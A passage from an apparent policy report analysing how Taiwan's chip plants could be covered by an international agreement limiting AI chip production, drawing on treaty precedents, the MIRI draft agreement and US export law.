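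2. After this Agreement enters into force, a chip-fabricating entity may accept it by delivering a written instrument to the depositary. The instrument takes effect after 30 days. The entity may withdraw on one year's notice.
3. The entity has the same duties as a Party to report and limit chip production and exports and to admit inspectors. It takes part in the Agency's decisions about chips, but its objection alone does not prevent consensus.
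4. The Agency's own staff carry out inspections in the entity's territory. Officials of a Party may join them only if the entity agrees.
5. Either side may take a dispute between the entity and a Party to final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration.
6. The Agency and the Parties call the entity by the name in Annex A in all documents, including visas, and may change that name only with its agreement. A Party that hosts a meeting admits the entity's delegates on the same terms as all others.
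7. The entity takes part solely for the purposes of this Agreement. Its participation does not affect its legal status or any Party's position on that status.

Paragraph 6 responds to the trouble in Cameroon and to an older dispute at the Asian Development Bank, which admitted China in 1986 and renamed Taiwan "Taipei, China" despite Taiwan's protests. Taiwan boycotted the bank's annual meetings for two years before returning under the new name.

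### Beijing's likely objections

Beijing could argue that the tuna and trade treaties set no precedent. Chinese delegates made a similar argument in 1991, when China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum together. They told reporters that the practice "would not be applicable to other international bodies", according to Qin. Beijing could add that limits on AI chips are closer to arms control than to trade, and that only states make arms control agreements. The sample clause partly addresses this objection by limiting Taiwan's vote to decisions about chips, but Beijing might still object.

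Beijing might also demand that Taiwan join only with Beijing's consent or as part of China's delegation. Interpol, the international police organization, imposed the second condition in 1984, when it admitted China and left Taiwan's representatives without a separate vote. Taipei would almost certainly refuse, and the agreement would then not cover the plants the clause was meant to include. Paragraph 2 is a milder concession to Beijing because it lets Taiwan join only after the agreement is in force. If the agreement needed China's ratification to take effect, China would therefore join before Taiwan.

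Inspections should be easier to settle. Taipei would not let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants, and Beijing would not want Taiwanese officials in Chinese data centers. Under paragraph 4, the agency's staff would carry out the inspections, so neither side would have to admit the other's officials.

China would have a good reason to accept some version of the clause. TSMC's plants supply China's American rivals. If Taiwan participated directly, an international agency would get the plants' shipment figures from Taiwan and could check them in Hsinchu. Otherwise, China would have to rely largely on figures from the US government.

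But Beijing would have more bargaining power over an AI agreement than it had in those negotiations. The Pacific governments could adopt their convention without China's vote, and the WTO's members could make China wait until they were ready to admit Taiwan too. An AI agreement would be much less useful without China, so Beijing could refuse to sign until the clause was removed. To keep it, the other governments would need to make Taiwan's participation a condition of accepting limits themselves, and Washington would have to be willing to insist on it.

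### Who would receive Taiwan's instrument

Even a well-drafted clause could fail if the agreement named the UN Secretary-General as depositary. The UN's lawyers might decide that a clause allowing customs territories to join overrides their usual practice on Taiwan, but they could also return Taiwan's instrument or ask the General Assembly, where Taiwan would probably lose.

A national government or the head of the new agency would be a safer depositary. New Zealand and the WTO's director-general have both accepted Taiwan's instruments, and neither had to decide whether Taiwan is a state. The Pacific convention also requires New Zealand to register it with the UN, so an agreement can be in the UN's treaty records even if the UN is not its depositary.

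The drafters of an AI agreement would have to include the clause from the start, because adding Taiwan later would normally take an amendment, which would give Beijing another chance to stop it. Liao's *A Possible Way to Join International Climate Change Legal Regime for Taiwan* explores a "carbon emission entity" modelled on the fishing entity, but the UN climate convention was already in force without such a category.

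## Keeping a treaty's rules without joining it: human rights, ozone and chemicals

If Beijing blocked a clause admitting Taiwan to an AI agreement, Taiwan could still publicly promise to follow the agreement's rules. It has made similar promises about nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and human rights, and it follows the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Other governments would want to know whether a promise about chips was legally binding, while Taiwan's concern would be whether keeping it exempted TSMC from any trade ban the agreement placed on non-members.

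### When a public promise binds a state

In May 1973 Australia took France to the UN's main court over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand brought a similar case. While the cases were pending, French leaders announced that the tests planned for 1974 would be France's last in the atmosphere. The president's office said this in June 1974, the president repeated it at a press conference in July, the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September, and the defence minister made a further statement in October. France signed no agreement with Australia or New Zealand.

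In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that France had bound itself to stop the tests. Because this gave Australia what it wanted, the Court did not rule on whether the tests were legal. The judges treated the French statements together as a single commitment, so no one statement had to be enough alone. Australia did not have to accept the promise for it to bind France, because France had made it publicly and meant to be bound.

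In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned this judgment and other cases into ten rules, the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States*. Under these rules, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind a state by a declaration, and other ministers may be able to do so within their own fields. The declaration can be spoken or written, and it can address one state, the whole world or a body that is not a state. For example, when King Hussein gave up Jordan's claims to the West Bank in 1988, he addressed the Palestine Liberation Organization as well as Israel and the rest of the world.

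A declaration must also be clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. Many official statements fail this test. In 1995 the five recognized nuclear powers gave assurances to countries without nuclear weapons, which doubted that the assurances were legally binding. The Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. A promise to "support the aims" of an AI agreement would commit Taiwan to almost nothing. It would do better to promise to report every shipment of AI processors within 30 days and to refuse export permits to any country that had reached its cap.

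A state cannot withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission lists three things to consider: any terms on withdrawal in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Suppose China accepted a cap on its own AI processors because Taiwan had promised to report the chips it sent to the United States. Taiwan could not then stop reporting just because an American customer complained. Taiwan could, however, include in the declaration a right to withdraw on a year's notice.

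A declaration creates no duties for other states unless they clearly accept them. For example, Taiwan could not use one to oblige the Netherlands to keep selling lithography machines to TSMC.

### Would a declaration bind Taiwan?

The Commission wrote its principles for states, and most governments do not recognize Taiwan as one. In a doctoral thesis on Taiwan, *The Application of International Human Rights Law to Unrecognised Entities*, Tsai (2015) argues that Taiwan's declarations should bind it anyway. The Commission compares a state's power to make binding declarations with its power to make treaties. Tsai infers that a government that can make treaties can also bind itself by declaration, and Taiwan regularly makes treaties with other governments.

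Tsai argues that Taiwan has this treaty power as a state if it meets the usual tests of statehood, and out of necessity if it doesn't, because no other government can carry out a treaty on the island. Tsai developed the second argument for human rights, and it relies partly on the idea that people keep their treaty rights when their government loses recognition. That idea has no equivalent for chips, but the argument from Taiwan's control of the island applies to chips at least as well, since only its government can stop a shipment at a Taiwanese port.

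Past declarations by bodies that are not recognized states offer some precedent, but it is limited. In 1982 the Palestinian leadership declared that it would follow the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war. Switzerland, the convention's depositary, considered the declaration valid, and the International Court of Justice mentioned Switzerland's view in 2004. Neither explained whether the declaration created legal duties. Armed groups in several countries have also declared that they will respect human rights or stop using landmines, and some lawyers consider several of these declarations binding.

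A firmer precedent comes from the international railway conventions. In 1964 East and West Germany each notified Switzerland that they had put the conventions' rules into their own law. Switzerland told the other members that the conventions would apply in both parts of Germany from January 1965. This worked because the members had already adopted a protocol that let territories join in this way. Tsai doubts that the two governments' domestic laws would have been enough without the protocol.

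Even if Taiwan's declaration were binding, it might not bind Taiwan towards every state. Some international lawyers accept that an unrecognized government can belong to a treaty without the treaty applying between it and the states that refuse to recognize it. By analogy, Taiwan could owe its chip promise to Japan, if Japan chose to rely on it, but not to China. The United States already regards Taiwan as bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing told the UN in 1972 that all treaty signatures and ratifications by Taipei since October 1949 were "null and void", so it would be awkward for Beijing to demand that Taiwan keep a later promise.

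If Japan, the European Union and the agreement's inspectorate replied in writing that they were relying on Taiwan's declaration, Taiwan would find it harder to argue later that the declaration was only a political gesture. Nobody could sue Taiwan at the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states, but Taiwan could offer in the declaration to accept binding arbitration.

There is a reasonable legal argument that such a declaration is binding, but no court has tested it in Taiwan's case. A cautious government would look for evidence that Taiwan would keep its word even if the declaration had no legal force.

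### Two human rights covenants become Taiwanese law

Taiwan's fullest attempt to follow treaties without joining them involves two UN covenants from 1966. One covers civil and political rights, such as fair trials and free movement, and the other covers economic and social rights, such as work and health care. The Republic of China signed both in 1967, when it still held China's UN seat, but had not ratified them when it lost the seat.

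A first attempt at ratification stalled after 2002, when legislators disagreed about a declaration on self-determination they had attached. In March 2009 the legislature approved both covenants without reservations, and President Ma Ying-jeou signed the ratifications on 14 May. Taiwan sent them to the UN, whose head of legal affairs replied about a month later that the Secretary-General could not accept them because of Resolution 2758.

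Taiwan's government had expected this refusal. Its constitutional court had indicated in 1993 that a properly concluded treaty becomes part of domestic law, but the refusal left it unclear whether Taiwan had properly concluded the two covenants. The legislature avoided the problem by passing a short implementing act in 2009. Article 2 gives the covenants' human rights provisions "domestic legal status". Article 8 required every government body to review its laws, regulations and practices and bring them into line within two years. In 2011 the legislature passed a similar act for the women's rights convention, after the UN had refused Taiwan's ratification in 2007.

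Tsai describes how judges then began to use the covenants differently. In 2004 the constitutional court had cited the civil rights covenant alongside American, Japanese and German law, as evidence that defendants everywhere may question the witnesses against them. In July 2013 it used the covenant, and a UN committee's comments on it, to decide that the constitutional right to freedom of movement also protects mainland Chinese citizens who have entered Taiwan legally. The covenant could therefore help mainland visitors facing expulsion, even though the UN does not let Taiwan join it.

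States that belong to the covenants report regularly to UN committees, which question their officials and publish recommendations. Those committees would not accept reports from Taiwan, so it organized its own review. It published reports in 2012 and invited ten foreign experts, including former members of UN committees, to assess them. Taiwanese campaign groups also submitted reports and met the experts. In March 2013 the experts questioned officials and published their conclusions. Two months later the Taipei High Administrative Court cited the experts' remarks on immigrants from Southeast Asia in two cases about visas for foreign spouses. Taiwan held further reviews in 2017 and 2022.

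The act produced real changes, but more slowly than the legislature intended. By June 2014, well after the two-year deadline, officials were still working through more than 260 laws and other measures that might conflict with the covenants. The experts had no power to enforce their advice. In 2013 they urged Taiwan to stop executions, and it executed six prisoners the following month.

Taiwan also chose its own reviewers, and no other government can bring a complaint against it under the covenants. The legislature could repeal the implementing act by an ordinary vote. Still, the alternative has been no review. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001, but as of 2014 it had never reported to the UN on rights in Taiwan, and the UN's committees had not discussed the subject.

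### How Taiwan avoided the ozone treaty's trade ban

No country stops trading with Taiwan over human rights, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol uses trade to put pressure on countries that have not joined. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronic parts. Article 4 bans trade in these chemicals, and in some products containing them, with "any State not party" to the protocol. Without this ban, factories could have moved to non-members and sold to members.

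Article 4(8) lets members allow trade with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties decides that the state fully complies with the limits on production and consumption and with the trade ban itself. The state must also have submitted the same data as a member. For example, according to the UN Environment Programme, Solomon Islands reported its 1992 data before joining in 1993, under a decision the parties had made on such reports.

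Taiwan could have met the technical conditions for the exception, but the exception applies to states, and the meeting that grants it includes China. British government papers from the early 1990s show how Taiwan's trading partners dealt with this. Britain had a direct interest because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production plants there.

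Officials first considered whether China's ratification might cover Taiwan. In *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol*, a letter from the Hong Kong government, Bradley (1991) raised two objections. Beijing would be unwise to take responsibility for Taiwan, because the Taiwanese could then put China in breach of the protocol whenever they liked. Taiwan's CFC quota would also become part of China's. An AI agreement that capped chip production and counted Taiwan as part of China would create the same problem, because China would be answerable for TSMC's output without being able to control it.

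At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British diplomats privately discussed two other solutions with European and other governments. The meeting could apply the protocol to Taiwan under its general power to take further action, or the parties could reach an informal understanding outside the meeting. Taiwan then made a public statement on the issue. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), this ended any prospect of China and the other parties agreeing for the foreseeable future.

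The parties could decide by a two-thirds majority, without China's agreement. But Hogwood, a British diplomat, wrote in *Montreal Protocol* (1993) that other governments were unlikely to force a vote. British environment officials called China's membership "the jewel in the crown", and nobody wanted to risk losing it over Taiwan.

Britain therefore decided to support an interpretation that the US State Department favoured. Article 4 bans trade with a "State not party", so if Taiwan was not a state, the ban did not apply to it. Here, Taiwan's lack of recognition helped its exporters. In *Montreal Protocol*, a legal opinion for the Foreign Office, Barrett (1993) considered this reading legitimate but rather literal, and noted that it did not fully fit the protocol's environmental aims. If the ban did cover Taiwan and the parties could not agree on an exemption, the result might be an "unliftable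 ban".

The European Community's regulation caused a further difficulty. It banned trade with "non-Parties", without the word "State", and the European Commission took this to include Taiwan. Britain pressed for the protocol's wording, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994) defined a "State not Party to the Protocol" instead.

This reading kept trade open but removed the main means of making Taiwan comply. Hogwood acknowledged that Britain could tell the Taiwanese it expected them to follow the protocol but would struggle to enforce this. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) suggested using general trade law. Taiwan had applied to join the GATT, the WTO's predecessor. GATT rules let members restrict trade to protect health if they did not discriminate unfairly. Even after Taiwan joined, Britain could restrict trade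 with it if Taiwan's policy on CFCs fell short, as long as Britain treated other countries with similar policies the same way. By the same logic, Taiwan would have a strong complaint if it kept the protocol's rules and Britain still singled it out.

The European Union later found a better solution. By 2000 its ozone regulation had a separate article on any "territory not covered by the Protocol". The trade ban applied to such a territory unless the European Commission found that its authorities fully complied and had submitted the required data. This worked like Article 4(8), but it did not require Taiwan to be a state and gave China no vote. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6 March 2006* (2006) dealt with trade with "the separate customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", and presumably granted the exemption. The ozone regulation's 2009 replacement kept the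 category, as the version published by the Government of Gibraltar shows.

Other governments' laws also provided for non-members that complied with the treaty. American rules reproduced by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, had a category for "nations complying with, but not joining, the Protocol". New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* allowed imports of some ozone-damaging chemicals from "a party or a complying country".

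Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol. It phased out CFCs and several other chemicals before 2010, and in 2007 it issued a regulation named after the protocol. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* records an import ban under that regulation and Taiwan's health grounds for the ban. Taiwanese officials also attended the parties' 2018 meeting in Ecuador, although Taiwan had no vote. It is hard to tell how much the threat of trade restrictions contributed. Britain had stopped threatening to restrict trade under the protocol, but Taiwan still depended on exports to countries that could have found other legal grounds for restrictions.

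### Why the chemical weapons treaty is stricter

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-members, but it makes no exception for those that follow its rules. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them but also have some civilian uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, can be turned into mustard gas in one step and is also used in inks and dyes.

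Since 29 April 2000, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been allowed to send Schedule 2 chemicals to, and receive them from, other "States Parties" only. The Montreal Protocol instead bans trade with states that have not joined, so a government can avoid its ban by arguing, as Britain did for CFCs, that Taiwan is not a state. That argument does not work for Schedule 2 chemicals, because a territory that is not a state cannot be a State Party.

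A government could instead argue that Taiwan is part of China, which joined the convention in 1997. But China would then have to declare Taiwan's chemical plants to the convention's inspectors and arrange access to them, and it cannot do either.

On the plain wording of the convention, Germany must stop a German supplier from selling thiodiglycol to a Taiwanese ink maker, even if the ink maker has perfect records and would welcome an inspection. A Taiwanese company that makes a Schedule 2 flame retardant cannot sell it to Japan either. The ink maker could look for a supplier in Taiwan, change its recipe, or buy from one of the few countries outside the convention, such as Egypt or Israel.

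The damage to Taiwan's chemical industry as a whole has probably been modest. Members may still trade with non-members in mixtures that contain only a little of a Schedule 2 chemical, and they may sell them the more common industrial chemicals in Schedule 3 if the buyer's government certifies their use. But there is little published evidence of how much business Taiwanese companies have lost.

Taiwan's government has repeatedly said it will follow the convention, according to *To Deepen and Broaden Our Presence*, an essay on Taiwan's foreign relations. The promise doesn't help the ink maker, because the convention gives its members no way to act on such a promise. The table compares how the two treaties treat non-members.

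| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trade rule | No trade in listed chemicals with "any State not party" | Schedule 2 trade only with "States Parties" |
| Exception for outsiders that comply | Yes, if a meeting of the parties agrees | None |
| Effect of deciding that Taiwan is not a state | The ban does not apply | The ban still applies |
| What Taiwan gained by complying | Continued trade, and a route to exemption under EU law | No relief from the Schedule 2 ban |

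### What a declaration on chips would need

Taiwan would first need to put its promise into law. The covenants act is a useful model because it made treaty provisions enforceable without the UN's consent. An act on chips could likewise make the AI agreement's limits legally binding in Taiwan, order the economics ministry to refuse permits for exports above them, and require TSMC to report its shipments. Repealing the act would take a vote in the legislature, whereas the ministry can withdraw a notice on its own.

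The act would also need a way to update its limits, because an AI agreement might revise its performance threshold every year, whereas the covenants have hardly changed since 1966. Legislators might refuse to adopt automatically the decisions of a body in which Taiwan had no vote. They could instead let the ministry adopt each change by notice unless the legislature objected within, say, 60 days.

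Taiwanese courts would probably do less to enforce a chip act than they have done to enforce the covenants. People bring human rights cases to claim rights for themselves, but few people in Taiwan would have a reason to sue the ministry for granting permits too freely, and TSMC and its customers would gain from more chip sales.

Outside review would therefore matter more. Foreign experts could judge Taiwan's human rights record largely from published laws and interviews, but reviewers of chip exports would need TSMC's confidential sales records and access to its plants. Quarterly checks would also be more sensible than a review every four or five years, when they might discover an excess shipment long after the buyer had used the chips to train a model.

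Taiwan also could not choose all the reviewers itself if it wanted Beijing to believe them. The AI agreement's inspectorate could nominate them and let Taiwan reject a limited number of names. The reviewers could work under an exchange of letters with Taiwan's economics ministry, like the one that widened nuclear inspections in 1998.

Taiwan would need to be careful about how it announced its commitments. A declaration must be public to be binding, but Taiwan's public statement in Copenhagen wrecked a private compromise. Taiwan's governments have often used treaty promises to support a claim to statehood. In 1999 the Democratic Progressive Party, which now governs Taiwan, argued that Taiwan should follow international conventions "as a sovereign nation". Beijing would react less strongly if the economics minister made the declaration in the official gazette after the main governments had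 settled the arrangement in private. The International Law Commission's principles allow a minister to be authorized to bind a state within his or her own field.

The agreement would need a clause that recognized Taiwan's compliance. Without one, a restriction on trade with non-members could be too strict or too weak. If it copied the chemical weapons treaty, members could not buy TSMC's processors or sell it machines, even if Taiwan complied fully. Members would be unlikely to accept that, because they would lose most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. If it copied the Montreal Protocol, members could decide that the ban did not cover Taiwan because it was not a state, and then buy from TSMC without any of the conditions the ban was meant to enforce.

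The European Union's approach to ozone avoids both outcomes. An equivalent clause for chips, not taken from any treaty, might read as follows:

1. The restrictions on trade with non-parties also apply to any territory that this Agreement does not cover.
2. The Agency exempts a territory if its authorities have put the limits in this Agreement into law, report the same data as a Party and admit the Agency's inspectors.
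3. The exemption covers AI processors leaving the territory and chipmaking equipment entering it. It takes effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of the Parties object.
4. The exemption continues until the Agency finds a serious breach and the authorities have had 90 days to correct it.

Under paragraph 3, the exemption would take effect unless most governments objected. China could not block it alone, whereas it could if the parties had to agree unanimously, and governments friendly to Taiwan would not have to vote for it openly. Under paragraph 4, Taiwan would not have to ask for the same status every year, which it once had to do at the Atlantic tuna commission.

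Taiwan would still have no say in setting the limits, which makes this arrangement worse for Taipei than membership as a customs territory. But Beijing might accept it more easily, because Taiwan would not sign the agreement, attend its meetings or be named in its text.

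## A draft AI agreement applied to TSMC

No AI agreement that limits chip production is in force, but researchers have drafted one in enough detail to show how it would apply to TSMC's plants. The draft has no clause allowing Taiwan to join, and it would let China veto sales of chipmaking machines to TSMC.

### What the draft requires

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

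The United States and China would lead the coalition of parties. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions too.

The draft would ban any AI training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A smaller run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site if it took more than 10^22 operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors could perform in about a week. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

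Article VI extends the monitoring to chip plants to prevent hidden stockpiles. The technical body must ensure that "all newly produced AI chips are immediately tracked and monitored" until their owners install them in declared facilities. Monitoring starts when a plant makes the logic chip or its memory and continues through packaging, testing and assembly. Where the technical body cannot monitor a plant, "production of AI chips will be halted". The Executive Council may also cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them and then withdraw.

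Parties may sell AI chips to each other with a presumption of approval, but the Council must agree unanimously to any sale of the equipment used to make them. Sales of AI chips or this equipment to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" face a presumption of denial. Parties also need authorization to sell non-parties ordinary chips made on processes of 28 nanometers or smaller. The US foundry rule covers only chips at 16 nanometers or smaller, so the draft covers far more products.

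### How the draft treats Taiwan

The preamble describes the parties as states. MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles, and none deals with ratification, a depositary or the conditions for entry into force. Negotiators would have to add provisions on all three, and Taiwan's position would depend heavily on those provisions.

Applied literally, the trade rule would harm the plants that most need monitoring. The Netherlands would presumably be a party, so ASML could not normally sell TSMC a lithography machine. Britain got around the ozone treaty's trade ban by arguing that Taiwan was not a state. That argument would fail here because the rule covers entities outside party states, and TSMC would still be one unless the parties treated Taiwan as part of China.

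Nvidia could still buy processors from TSMC under Article VI, which restricts only what parties sell. However, Article V requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before any transfer of AI chips. South Korean companies would probably need authorization to send TSMC the memory that it packages with those processors. TSMC would keep its customers for a while but slowly lose the machines and parts it needs to supply them.

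Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on Article III that "Taiwan complicates our agreement concept". They suggest an arrangement like the three-way agreement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites. They would also encourage Taiwan to declare that it considers itself bound and will accept inspections.

But these suggestions appear only in the commentary. Even if Taiwan declared that it would follow every article, the presumption against selling it machines would still apply. Article VI would need an exemption for territories that comply, like the one in the European Union's ozone regulation.

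### The draft's duties one at a time

The table shows which routes could apply each of the draft's main duties to TSMC. The last three columns assume that negotiators have written the duty into the text.

| Duty | US rules | Taiwanese law | US-Taiwan agreement | Entity clause | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every AI chip made | Only chips sold outside the United States | Exports through permits, production with a new act | Yes, with a new act | Yes, with a new act | Yes, with a new act |
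| Ship only to monitored sites | Yes, except within the United States | Yes, through permits | Yes | Yes | Yes, through permits |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Only if Taipei agrees | With a new act | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exchange of letters |
| Stop or cap production | Only indirectly, through machines | Exports through quotas, production with a new act | Yes, with a new act | Yes, with a new act | Yes, with a new act |
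| Punish evasion | Fines, prison and denial orders | Prison, once AI chips are on the control list | Taiwan promises to prosecute | Arbitration, plus Taiwanese law | Only through Taiwanese law |
| Stay bound | Until BIS changes the rule | Until the ministry or legislature changes it | Until a notice period ends | Until a notice period ends | No arbitrary withdrawal, but no court has tested this |

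Taiwan could use export permits to count AI chips as they leave the island, but this would miss chips in a warehouse or a Taiwanese data center. A Taiwanese law could cover those chips by requiring TSMC and the packaging firms to report what they produce. Inspectors could then check the reports against memory shipments, since only two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Suppose South Korean suppliers sent Taiwan six million stacks of memory in a year, and each processor used six. That would be enough for a million processors. If TSMC reported 800,000, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 1.2 million stacks. South Korea could supply the shipment figures without Taiwan's help.

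**Shipping to monitored sites.** An H200 counts as about one H100 under the draft's measure, so a buyer with two eight-chip H200 servers in one building stays at the limit of 16, while a buyer with three must declare the site. An official in Taipei reviewing a permit application for one server therefore needs to know how many the buyer already has. Only the technical body would have that information, so whichever route Taiwan used, it would need a way to ask that body about a buyer before issuing a permit.

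**Inspectors.** The draft leaves the methods for monitoring plants to an annex, but the commentary mentions a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants, and could weigh the vehicles that left and x-ray some of them. Inspectors at the exits of TSMC's packaging plants could count finished processors without seeing how TSMC makes them. Processors would be easier to recognize there than at earlier stages, because packaging adds the memory.

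A harder problem is who would see the results. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, so China would get TSMC's production data and possibly its customers' designs. An arrangement with Taiwan could avoid this by limiting inspectors to recording the number and type of chips and the buyer.

**Punishing evasion.** American penalties are the harshest, but the US government has not always enforced its rules. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in November 2026 after reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). If Taiwan made the same conduct a crime, its prosecutors could act when American officials did not. An entity clause or a US-Taiwan agreement would give other governments a way to complain if neither Taiwan nor the United States acted.

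A party may leave the draft agreement on 12 months' notice. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country or permanently disable them. If this rule applied to Taiwan, it would lose TSMC's plants by leaving. It is hard to imagine Taiwan's legislature approving such a rule. A milder rule could stop sales of new machines to a territory that withdrew, which would still hurt TSMC within a few years.

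Amendments raise a similar difficulty because they take effect once the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could lower a production cap without asking anyone else. Taiwan would probably accept the original limits only if it could reject later changes, and the Council would then need to decide what happened to the exemption if Taiwan rejected one.

### Can export law limit production or sales to American buyers?

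US export law controls the movement of goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can regulate exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, but it has no general power over what a foreign company makes. TSMC could make a million AI processors and store them in Hsinchu without a US licence, because it would need one only to ship them or hand them to someone else.

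None of the three powers covers shipments from Taiwan to Texas, because they are imports into the United States. BIS could require a licence if a processor went first to a server factory in Mexico, but the customer could avoid this by shipping directly. BIS could also require a licence when TSMC delivers a die to another packaging company in Taiwan, but this would not cover the processors TSMC packages itself.

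BIS could try to control production through TSMC's machines. American equipment and spare parts are exported from the United States, so BIS could require a licence for them and attach conditions. For example, it could license supplies to TSMC's plants only if the company kept to a production cap and reported every AI chip, including those going to Texas. The 2018 act lists meeting the country's declared international obligations among the purposes of export controls.

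Withholding spare parts would be a clumsy way to enforce a cap. If the cap were five million AI processors a year and TSMC made 50,000 too many, the company might reasonably expect Washington to overlook the excess, because withholding the parts would also cut Apple's supply of phone chips.

Import law would fit sales to American buyers better. In 2018 the United States used Section 232, the law behind its planned chip tariffs, to set quotas on South Korean steel. The president could set a similar quota on AI processors, but would first have to find that the imports threatened national security. Companies could challenge that finding in court if the quota's real purpose was to carry out a treaty.

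A new statute would be more secure. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed an act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. Congress could likewise require a licence to own AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s and set a national total. The law would cover chips from Arizona as well as Taiwan, and the United States could apply it without Taipei's help.

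Taiwan could also limit the supply through its export permits, but it would be very unlikely to risk refusing a shipment to Microsoft unless the US government had asked for the limit in writing, preferably in an agreement between AIT and TECRO.

Relying on export law alone would be a serious defect in a treaty between rivals, because China would accept limits on its own chips while the American side relied on a law that does not apply to American purchases.

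### When the agreement could take effect

Negotiators might want the agreement to take effect only once it covers most of the world's leading-edge plants. Suppose it required ratification by states with 90 percent of leading-edge capacity. Other governments could reach that threshold without Taiwan only if Taiwan had 10 percent or less of the capacity.

Taiwan's share is much larger by any estimate. In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, its foreign minister, Lin (2026), puts it at more than 90 percent of advanced-node chips, a term that can cover several processes. Borecraft's rough estimates give Taiwan about 69 percent of 2-nanometer capacity, before counting Samsung.

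The outcome also depends on who counts Taiwan's capacity. In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen for simple arithmetic, the world can make 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month, with 90,000 in Taiwan, 6,000 in the United States, 3,000 in South Korea and 1,000 in China.

| How the agreement counts capacity | Who takes part | Share counted | Does it take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In states that have ratified, with Taiwan separate | United States, South Korea and China | 10% | No |
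| In states that have ratified, with Taiwan as part of China | China alone | 91% | Yes |
| Under verified controls | The three states, but no plants in Taiwan | 10% | No |
| Under verified controls | The three states and 80,000 wafers of capacity in Taiwan | 90% | Yes |
| Under verified controls | The three states and all plants in Taiwan | 100% | Yes |

If the UN Secretary-General were the depositary and followed the UN's usual practice, he might count Taiwan's plants as China's. China's ratification alone could then bring the agreement into force, even if no inspector had visited TSMC's plants in Hsinchu. Drafters should avoid this even if they have no sympathy for Taiwan's claims, because the threshold for entry into force would no longer measure how many plants the agreement covered.

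Counting "capacity under verified controls" would solve the problem, because a plant would count once inspectors had confirmed that they could track its AI chips, whichever government controlled the territory. A suitable clause, not taken from the draft, might read: "The limits in this Agreement apply once the Agency has verified its controls at plants with 90 percent of leading-edge capacity." An annex would have to define which processes are leading-edge and set a date for measuring capacity.

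The agreement would need to start in two steps, because the inspection agency would have to exist before it could verify anything. The United States and China could create the agency by ratifying the agreement, and the limits on chips would follow once it reached 90 percent. The nuclear test ban treaty is a partial precedent. It still lacks some of the ratifications it needs, but a preparatory commission has built and run most of its monitoring network.

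This method would also let Taiwan delay the limits by refusing access to inspectors, even though it could not vote on the agreement. In the example, the limits could not start until inspectors had verified 80,000 of Taiwan's 90,000 wafers. Beijing would object to Taiwan having this power, and other governments might worry about it too. They could reduce the risk of delay by settling Taiwan's terms before they ratified.

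### The US-China AI dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They remain far from an agreement like MIRI's. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

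On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives Beijing's account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

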